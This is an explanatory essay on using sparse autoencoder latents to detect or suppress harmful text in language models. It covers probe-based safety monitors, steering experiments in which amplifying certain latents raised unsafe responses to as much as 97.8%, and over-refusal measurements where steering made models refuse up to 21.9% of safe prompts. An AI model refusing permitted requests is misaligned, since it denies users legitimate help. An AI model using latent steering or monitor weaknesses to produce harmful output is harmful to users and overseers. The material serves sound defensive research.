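# Sparse autoencoder latents in content moderation: detection only, or intervention as well

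## What a sparse autoencoder extracts and how a moderation system can use it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. The result is a sparse code, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Each entry is called a latent, and it "fires" when its value is above zero. Some latents fire mostly on Korean text or legal citations, others on threats, slurs or requests for dangerous instructions. A latent that fires on threats is useful for content moderation, the work of finding harmful or forbidden text and acting on it.

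Suppose such a latent fires while a language model processes a threatening message. In detection-only use, the operator flags the message and lets a rule, a second model or a person decide what happens next, without changing the language model's computation. In intervention, the operator changes that computation by turning the latent down, or by turning up another associated with refusing, so that the model writes something different. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an early Anthropic study of SAEs, listed both uses among the things a good decomposition would allow. Detection only requires the latent to fire on the right text, while intervention requires that adjusting a latent change the right behaviour and leave the rest alone.

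### What the activations hold

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the running version of this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so a vector that an engineer adds after layer 20 reaches every later layer as if layer 20 had produced it.

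Reading the stream is harder, because a single number in a network rarely stands for one thing. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions because each concept gets a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate, and the directions may overlap a little.

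Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes little interference so long as few features are present at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference when two neighbouring features in the pentagon are active together at strength 1. Their directions lie 72° apart, so a reading along one of them gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference. Large models have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions,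 but Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks.

### The encoder, the decoder and the error

An SAE tries to recover those overlapping directions. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\sigma$, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The output $z$, called the sparse code, has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The reconstruction error $e$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce.

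Without some pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary this wide could copy its input by using every latent at once, and the code would explain nothing. The older remedy is an L1 penalty. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

so every unit of latent activity has a price, which $\lambda$ sets. TopK is blunter: keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$, set the others to zero, and train on the reconstruction term alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK, partly because the L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to fire. Their team at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, and 7% of those latents were dead, meaning that they had stopped firing altogether. Smaller dictionaries are easier to come by. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release from the Qwen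 team, has SAEs for every layer of seven models. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each layer gets a dictionary of about 64,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 may fire on a token.

SAEs are trained without labels, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known, with an encoder that detects and a decoder that generates. In moderation, a detector needs only the encoder's output, while an intervention usually shifts the model's activations along the decoder direction. A latent's encoder weights and decoder direction can be different vectors.

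After training, someone has to find out what each latent responds to. "Feature" here means the concept that a latent is supposed to represent, which may not match what the latent actually responds to. According to a history of the field on Astral Codex Ten, a latent thought to represent "God" could turn out to fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. "Harm-correlated latent" is the cautious term for a latent that fires more often or more strongly on harmful text than on harmless text, because it doesn't imply that the latent causes anything.

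The error term $e$ also matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. This means that much of what GPT-4 uses is in $e$, and no latent represents it. That is also a reason to edit a latent by adding only the resulting change to $x$, which preserves $e$, instead of replacing $x$ with the edited reconstruction.

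### A case with three dimensions and five latents

This example shows the arithmetic using an invented model with three-dimensional activations and an SAE with five latents. For simplicity, the encoder uses the decoder directions as its weights, all biases are zero, and TopK keeps two latents. A message that threatens its reader produces the activation x = (1.0, 0.2, 2.0).

| Latent | Supposed feature | Decoder direction | Match with x | Value after TopK |
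|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | addressing the reader as "you" | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | sport | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | threats | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | violent film plots | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | polite thanks | (0, −0.8, −0.6) | −1.36 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (1.0, 0, 2.0), and the error is (0, 0.2, 0), which has length 0.2. If the SAE had kept every positive match, latents 2 and 4 would also have fired, giving a reconstruction of (0.68, 0.2, 2.24) and an error of length 0.4. The sparser code is more accurate here because the match on latent 4 was interference.

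A detector stops at the last column: latent 3 stands at 2.0, above a threshold of, say, 1.5, and the message gets a flag. An intervention goes on to change x, in one of several ways:

- Deletion, or zero ablation, sets latent 3 to zero. This subtracts 2.0 times its direction and leaves (1.0, 0.2, 0).
- Clamping sets the latent to a fixed value whatever the input produced. A clamp at 5 adds 3.0 times the direction and gives (1.0, 0.2, 5.0).
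- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, x + αd, without regard to the latent's current value.

With α = −2, steering happens to give the same result as deletion on the threat. On a friendly message about a football match, with activation (1.0, 0.8, 0), the threat latent is inactive, so deletion does nothing, but steering still changes the activation to (1.0, 0.8, −2.0). Conditional steering avoids this by steering only when a detector fires.

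Suppose a film synopsis has activation (−1.6, 0, 1.2), which is twice the direction of latent 4, "violent film plots". The synopsis contains no threat, but the threat latent is 1.2 because the two directions overlap. Real training would adjust the encoder to reduce such misfires. A detector with its threshold at 1.5 does not flag the synopsis. Deletion without a threshold subtracts 1.2 from the last coordinate, which weakens a harmless concept by lowering the match with "violent film plots" from 2.0 to 1.28. A collateral effect is a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a latent in real models is "rarely clean".

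### Where latents fit in a moderation pipeline

A typical pipeline around a chat model checks the user's input, lets the model generate a reply, and checks the reply before or while the user sees it. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) does both checks with a separate language model, which classifies prompts and responses as separate tasks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a staged design in which each stage can block a prompt, allow it, or escalate it to a more capable stage. After the final check, the operator may withhold the reply, show a refusal, or send the case to a human reviewer.

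The large developers build their checks in layers too. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI screens the traffic of GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse with a fast topical classifier, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see a response. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also read the model's activations with a trained probe, which in its simplest form is linear.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that engineers train, with labels, directly on the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the basic version as an average over the n tokens of a text:

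$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the learned direction. A logistic function turns the score, plus a bias, into a number between 0 and 1, and if that number exceeds a threshold, the system can start a mitigation instead of continuing the reply. Their cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. They used the linear probe only as a baseline. The probe they selected passes the activations through a small neural network and then gives some tokens more weight than others. Google DeepMind drew on these findings for the probes it has deployed in user-facing Gemini to catch cyberattack requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a linear probe screens all of Claude's traffic and whatever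 it flags goes to an ensemble of the probe and a stronger classifier.

These two companies describe already using trained probes at the point where SAE latents would do the detecting, which makes probes the natural alternative to any latent-based detector. A probe takes all of x as input, including the part that an SAE would leave in the error, but it needs labelled examples from the start and gives a single score without showing which concepts produced it.

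Reading activations adds little time when the model is already processing the text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured about 4 extra milliseconds for a probe that uses the model's own forward pass, compared with 50 to 90 for a separate guard model. An SAE encoder requires more computation than a single probe, so the 4-millisecond figure does not apply directly to SAEs.

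Latents can be read at more points in the pipeline than they can usefully be changed:

| Point in the pipeline | Reading latents | Changing latents |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes the prompt | Possible; serves as the input check | Possible; the edit carries over into the reply |
| The model writes the reply | Possible at every token | Possible at every token |
| The reply is finished | Possible; serves as the output check | Too late; the operator can block it, review it or have the model write another |

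Detection and intervention can both make the system refuse too much. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, typically one that looks like a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", where the word "kill" triggers the refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a test set of such safe prompts, distinguishes full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model answers part of the question and declines the rest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts both full and partial refusals in its over-refusal rate, as a share of all safe prompts. A detector raises that rate when it blocks a safe prompt, and an intervention raises it when it causes the model to decline one. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic reports that its system refused 0.05%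 of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, but most of those queries presumably did not resemble XSTest prompts.

### Text from people and text from the model

A language model can process any text for scoring, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the *Qwen-Scope* toxicity classifier, the model processes a finished text in "prefill mode", producing activations but no reply, and the SAE encodes those activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to detect whether a machine wrote a finished text.

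Intervention, such as deleting the threat latent while a model processes a forum post, changes the model's internal state but not the post. At worst, the model could stop registering the threat while the threat remained on the forum. For posts that people write, latents are therefore useful only for detection, and the remedies are still removal, warning or review.

Much of what is ordinarily called moderation deals with content from users. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the copy provided by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines content moderation in terms of illegal or rule-breaking content "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. A social network that hosts such content can use latents only to detect it. A company that runs a chatbot can also intervene in the chatbot's replies if it has access to the model's activations. A customer who rents a closed model and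 receives only text does not have this access.

The same text can pass through both situations. If someone asks an assistant to draft an abusive message, the assistant's operator could intervene while the model is writing. Once the user posts the draft on a social network, the network can score it and act on the score, as with any other post, but the computation that produced it is over.

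## Latents that respond to harm and latents that cause it

A dictionary of 64,000 latents is too large to inspect by hand, so anyone who wants a latent for threats has to rank them with an automatic score and look closely only at the top of the list. Most scores in use measure when a latent fires, and in experiments so far, the latents they rank highest have often been poor choices for intervention.

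### Finding candidates

The simplest method contrasts averages. An engineer runs the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, averages each latent's value over each set, and sorts the latents by the difference. (The rule in *Qwen-Scope* compares how often a latent fires instead of how strongly.)

The contrast can also be between two versions of one model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after problematic fine-tuning (further training) and keeping the latents whose activations differed most. With this approach, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a toxic-persona latent that both predicts and controls a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the opposite end of the ranking,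 the latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice, in an SAE with 2 million latents. Several related to a helpful assistant and were causally linked to aligned behaviour. A contrast can therefore find latents that affect behaviour, but it would also list latents that merely shifted along with them. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes the latent.

Attribution estimates the result of such an experiment without running it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines the effect of deleting a latent with value $a$ as the change in some score $m$ of the output, which could be how strongly the model favours opening its reply with a refusal. Running the model again for each of 64,000 latents would take too long, so the method uses the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the latent changes:

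$$m(a=0) - m(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the refusal score with respect to every latent. If a latent's activation is 2.0 and its gradient is 0.3, deleting it should lower the refusal score by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this is reliable only for small changes. Deleting a strongly active latent is a large change, so latents with high attribution scores are only candidates until ablation confirms their effect.

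An engineer can also search for latents by description. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, so an engineer can find a candidate latent for "threats" in a few seconds. The descriptions summarise the texts that activate a latent and don't describe what happens when someone changes it.

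### How Safe-SAIL chooses SAEs and labels latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of selection to safety topics, using the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They collected queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each one while changing as little else as possible, which gave them 10,000 pairs. For each latent, they then calculated the share of pairs in which it fired on the original but not on the rewrite.

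They first used this count to choose between SAEs, because labelling every latent in every SAE would cost too much. At layer 17 they compared SAEs that allow different numbers of latents to fire at once, and counted the latents that separated more than a quarter of the pairs:

| SAE at layer 17 | Latents allowed to fire | Reconstruction error (mean square) | Latents separating over 25% of pairs | Safety latents after filtering |
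|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| Feed-forward output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| Feed-forward output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| Feed-forward output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

The SAE that reproduced the activations best contained no usable safety latents, so a moderation team that chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst SAE in the comparison. Weng and colleagues explain that safety topics are rare and take up a small part of the model's activation space, so fewer latents specialise in them as the code becomes less sparse.

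Within the chosen SAE, a latent counts as safety-related if more than three quarters of the queries that activate it contain the concept (precision above 0.75) and it fires on more than a fifth of the queries that contain the concept (recall above 0.2). The recall threshold is low because one latent often covers only a sub-topic. A reasoning model then writes an explanation of the latent, and a language model tests the explanation by using it to predict which segments of a text will activate the latent. Using eight segments instead of individual tokens cut the cost by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token ones.

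The final collection has 1,758 labelled latents. With DeepSeek-R1, the best of three explainers, the predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.33, so the labels are useful but imprecise. One case study tracked three latents for adult websites. A latent at layer 26 activated on explicit sites, while two at layer 17 responded to surface patterns in the addresses. All three barely activated on onlyfans.com, although the model classified it as an adult site with high confidence, presumably by other means.

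These findings concern when latents fire, and Weng and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational. They also ran a small intervention test on two latents. Turning up a pornography latent raised the rate of unsafe responses from 22%, with the latent at zero, to 74% at the highest strength. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 49.8% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Turning up a profanity latent raised the rate of unsafe responses to abusive English queries from 0% to 97.8%, with MMLU at 38%. These two latents can therefore cause harmful text, but the test doesn't establish that harmful text depends on them. The results also don't include a rate for the unmodified model, so they don't show how much setting the latents to zero reduced unsafe responses, if at all.

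### Correlating latents with what the model writes

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, rank latents by how the model's reply turns out instead of by topic. They let the model write, mark each reply as a success or a failure, and correlate that outcome with each latent's activation on the tokens that the model generated:

$$r_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

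Here $z_i$ is the latent's highest value during the reply and $y$ is the outcome. On a safety test, refusing a harmful request counts as success. They ignore the prompt because activations there reflect how the model processes its input, whereas activations during the reply are closer to what it produces. To steer, they add the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by the latent's average value in successful replies, at each generated token.

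A latent that correlates with good outcomes while the model writes may do nothing useful when it is amplified. One version of the method, CorrSteer-A, takes the best-correlated latent from each layer. CorrSteer-P also tests each of these by steering with it and discards those that don't improve results. The number that pass depends heavily on the task. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, 27 of 31 candidates passed for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 passed for the exam MMLU-Pro.

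Of 108 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, Gemma-2 2B refused 47% without steering and 74% with CorrSteer-A, with a standard deviation of 9 points over five runs. The latents responsible for the increase included some related to refusal, which are different from latents that recognise harm.

Cho and colleagues also tried subtracting the latents that correlated with failure, which comes close to what a moderator would do by suppressing a "harm" latent. It barely worked:

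| Intervention on Gemma-2 2B | HarmBench refusals | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 14.0% |
| Add success latents, one per layer | 67.5% | 17.6% |
| Subtract a single failure latent | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Subtract failure latents, one per layer | 47.9% | 0.7% |

Their explanation is that a latent can be active in failed replies and inactive in successful ones without causing the failure, so subtracting its direction only adds noise. Steering with randomly chosen latents reduced accuracy on MMLU from 52% to 6%, far below guessing.

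Adding success latents also makes the model refuse more safe prompts. In a sweep over steering strengths, full strength raised refusals on HarmBench from 46% to 60%, but it also raised over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts from 2.4% to 21.9%. At half strength, the rates were 55% and 9.5%. At double strength, the model broke down and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method does not cause excessive over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the 21.9% rate at full strength.

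### Why a firing pattern may not predict an effect

The way an SAE is trained partly explains this. A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction has to help reconstruct the activation when it does. Reconstruction is the only link between the two, and the standard training objective doesn't depend on the text that the model goes on to write. A latent can therefore detect violent passages accurately even if later layers hardly use its decoder direction, or use it for something that its label doesn't mention.

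*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) made this gap measurable. It distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads (input features) from latents that have an understandable effect on the text it writes (output features). Each latent gets a score for each role, and both scores start from the same list of tokens. The list comes from the "logit lens", which multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token predictions. The 20 tokens with the highest resulting values are the ones the latent should promote if its direction reached the output directly.

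The input score comes from texts that activate the latent strongly. It is the fraction of the most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list of 20. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", turn the latent up by a large amount, and look at the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

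$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

If turning up the latent makes the model likely to write one of its own listed words, the output score is high.

Two latents from Gemma-2 show the difference. One, at layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its word list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

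Among 100 randomly chosen latents per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2, few had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while both were low in the layers between. This is a problem for moderation because abstract concepts are often found in the middle layers. Both scores depend on particular words, so a latent for menace in general, which isn't tied to specific words, could score low on both and still affect the model.

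Removing latents with low output scores improved steering. The model produced 0.5 to 0.6 words from the latent's list per generated text without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 with the strictest filter. Part of this improvement is expected, because the filter and the measure of success use the same word list. A rerun on AxBench, a public benchmark whose own results came out a few months earlier, is a more independent check.

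*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found another weakness in rankings based on firing statistics. SAEs tend to split one concept among several latents, and the top-ranked latents can leave some of these out. Latents whose representations resembled the direction of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could improve on the ranking alone.

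### AxBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on both detection and intervention. It drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 chat models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. Methods that need labelled data got 144 training examples per concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, texts that use a related word in a different sense. Its measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

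In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method steered its replies toward the concept. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. For each concept, each method used the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions, and its final score came from the other half.

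| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs no SAE and beat the SAE latents on both tasks. Prompting, which means instructing the model to include the concept, performed far better than either on steering.

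The two SAE rows show the gap between detecting and steering most clearly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent that detected each concept best, detection went from mediocre to nearly as good as a probe, and steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was excellent at detection and very poor at steering, so the gap is not specific to SAEs. The high detection scores may be less impressive than they look, because texts that a language model writes to order seem to be fairly easy to sort. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

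Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the latents' labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. The judge grades each reply against the label, so a good latent with a bad label can score poorly.

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on the larger Gemma model and dropped latents with an output score below 0.1. The SAE scores rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. They base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But their rerun without the filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for gains of only about 86% and 21%. The filter also removes every concept whose latent scores too low, while the other methods' averages include all concepts. Unlike a researcher, a moderator who needs to suppress threats can't move on to another concept and has to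 work with whatever latents exist for threats.

### The reply of May 2026

*Steering LLMs?* takes its labels for latents from the topic tags that users gave to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each latent and each post, the method computes the share of tokens on which the latent fires, and predicts the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. It then matches latents to tags by F1, which combines precision and recall, with a correction so that common tags don't have an advantage over rare ones. It discards pairs with a low output score and runs the AxBench steering test on the 50 best of the rest.

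SAE scores from several forums were about level with the score of around 0.6 that AxBench reported on the same model for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. They were well above the best score for difference of means on this model, which was 0.322. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore holds for some baselines, but not for prompting, which still scored higher.

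A good deal changed between the two tests:

| | Wu and colleagues | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A language model's descriptions of activating texts | Topics that users had assigned to posts |
| Latents tested | A sample from Neuronpedia's list | The best 50 matches after filtering |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAEs | Less sparse | Very sparse, about 10 latents active per token |
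| Edit | Add a multiple of the decoder direction | Clamp the latent, keeping the reconstruction error |
| Strength | Chosen for each concept | Chosen for each pair of latent and tag |

*Steering LLMs?* describes AxBench as using one strength for all latents and presents this difference, shown in the last row, as important. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept, so this difference probably explains little. Sparsity also made little difference in the reply's experiments. Better selection did help. When both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels, the latents the new method picked steered better than random ones.

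Some of the gain also comes from simpler concepts. Prompting improved on the new labels as well, which suggests that labels like "baseball" are easier to work into a reply than the average Neuronpedia description. The LoRA figure comes from the old concepts, so the near tie is between SAEs on easier concepts and LoRA on harder ones.

The reply complicates the argument of Arad and colleagues, because choosing latents only by when they fire, without the output score, reduced steering performance only modestly. So with careful labels, a latent that tracks a topic can often make the model write about that topic. The paper still describes steering with latents as a kind of "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in production.

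Both tests measure how well a method adds a concept to a reply, which limits their use for moderation, because suppressing harm means removing one. The closest evidence on removal is the poor result Cho and colleagues got from subtracting failure latents.

### A violence latent, worked through

The selection rule in *Safe-SAIL* shows how a violence latent can end up covering news and history. In one of its contrasting pairs, the original text is a news report in which a man stabs two workers at a foot spa and police shoot him dead. The rewrite instead describes "an incident" and a "physical altercation". Because the original belongs to the violence set, the rule favors a latent that fires on it but not on the rewrite, even though there is nothing wrong with publishing the report.

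Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests and the operator reads such a latent on each of them. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of request | Requests | Latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a threat or an attack | 100 | 90 |
| News, history and fiction about violence | 400 | 320 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 95 |

The latent fires on 505 requests, of which 90 are dangerous, so if a detector blocked all 505, 82% of those blocks would be mistakes. The latent works quite well as a first stage, though, because it passes only 5% of the traffic to a more careful classifier, and that 5% includes 90% of the dangerous requests. The classifier can weigh the violence latent together with other signals, such as whether the user is asking for instructions. A student who wants a summary of a battle still gets it, after a slight delay.

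Deleting the latent affects the same 505 requests, 415 of which are harmless. The effect depends on how later layers use the latent's decoder direction, which can't be determined from the firing counts. If they use it to choose words about violence, the summary of the foot spa report could become as vague as the rewrite and omit the stabbing and the shooting. The dangerous replies might also become vaguer, but a plan for an attack can be usable without violent words. If later layers barely use the direction, deletion changes little and the dangerous replies still go out.

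Deletion could also make the model less safe if the model relies on the latent to recognise requests it should refuse. Suppose the latent's activation is 3.0 on a request for help with an attack, and the gradient of the refusal score is 0.4. The attribution formula then predicts that deletion lowers the refusal score by 1.2. Weng and colleagues observed a pattern consistent with this when they compared a request about child trafficking in English and in Hindi. Latents for exploitation and trafficking fired on the English request and the model refused, but in Hindi one of those latents fell from 0.62 to zero, others weakened, and the model gave a harmful answer. The comparison is correlational, and the Hindi prompt differs in other ways, but it is still a reason to test what a harm-correlated latent contributes to refusals before deleting it.

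## Reading latents as a harm detector

Reading a latent does not change the model's refusals, so a detector avoids the danger of deleting one. It still has to separate harmful text from harmless text at least as well as a simpler classifier. The toxicity classifier the Qwen team published in *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026 is a useful first case because it adds almost nothing to the latents themselves.

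### The Qwen-Scope classifier

The team used toxic and clean texts in 13 languages. For each language, it set aside 2,000 of each type for choosing latents and 500 of each for testing. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B processed every text, and an SAE at each layer encoded the activations.

A latent has one value per token, but a moderator has to decide about a whole text. The classifier therefore takes the latent's highest value anywhere in the text and records only whether it exceeds a threshold:

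$$h_{i,f} = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

Here $a_{i,t,f}$ is the value of latent $f$ at token $t$ of text $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team set $\epsilon$ to zero, so a weak activation on a single token counts as much as strong activation throughout the text.

The next step ranks the latents at each layer by how much more often they fire on toxic texts than on clean ones:

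$$\Delta_f = \Pr(h_{i,f}=1 \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(h_{i,f}=1 \mid \text{clean})$$

The classifier keeps the top $K$ latents as its list $S$ and flags a text if any of them fires on any token:

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{f \in S}\,\max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

Four invented latents show how this works:

| Latent | Fires on toxic texts (of 2,000) | Fires on clean texts (of 2,000) | Δ |
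|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,500 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Swear words | 900 | 20 | 0.44 |
| Addressing the reader as "you" | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| One rare slur | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |

With K = 2, the detector flags a text when the insult latent or the swearing latent fires. With K = 3, it would also flag every text that activates the "you" latent, including half of the clean ones. The slur latent never fires on clean text but still ranks last, because the ranking favors latents that fire often. A real dictionary has better candidates for third place, but a precise latent for a rare kind of abuse can still rank too low to be selected.

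Once the list exists, the classifier has no weights to learn, and a moderator can trace each flag to a latent, a layer and a token. On English text, its best F1 was above 0.90 for both models. The strongest layers were in a narrow band in the middle and later parts of the network, and latents beyond the first few helped little.

That F1 is slightly inflated because it comes from the layer that scored best on the test texts. The team also tried choosing the layer without using the test texts, by taking the layer whose best latent had the largest Δ. This was usually the best layer or close to it. Combining the top latent from each of several layers improved results somewhat further, mostly in languages where no single layer worked well.

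*Qwen-Scope* reports that a tenth of the discovery data, or about 200 toxic and 200 clean texts per language, was enough to keep about 99% of the performance. It gives this as a reason to use latents instead of training another classifier, but it reports no linear probe trained on the same texts, so the result doesn't show that a probe would have needed more data.

Latents chosen on English text transferred well to several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. When the team chose latents separately in each language, the top-ten lists overlapped most between related languages and in the middle layers. The latents therefore seem to capture partly a shared idea of toxicity and partly the words of one language. A platform with Amharic users would do better to repeat the selection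 in Amharic, which requires only a few hundred labelled texts.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Half of the texts in this test are toxic, while on most services harmful text is a small share of the total. Precision depends heavily on that share. For a detector with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, when a share $\pi$ of the traffic is harmful,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

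A detector that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test. The same detector on 10,000 texts gives these results:

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Harmful texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

When 1% of texts are harmful, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, and F1 falls to 0.15 although the detector has not changed. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.9%. On a test with 500 clean texts, that is four or five errors, too few to estimate the rate reliably. A team that plans to block text automatically therefore needs a much larger clean sample than the one in *Qwen-Scope*. The detector could still serve as a first filter, since it would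 pass only 11% of the traffic to the next stage.

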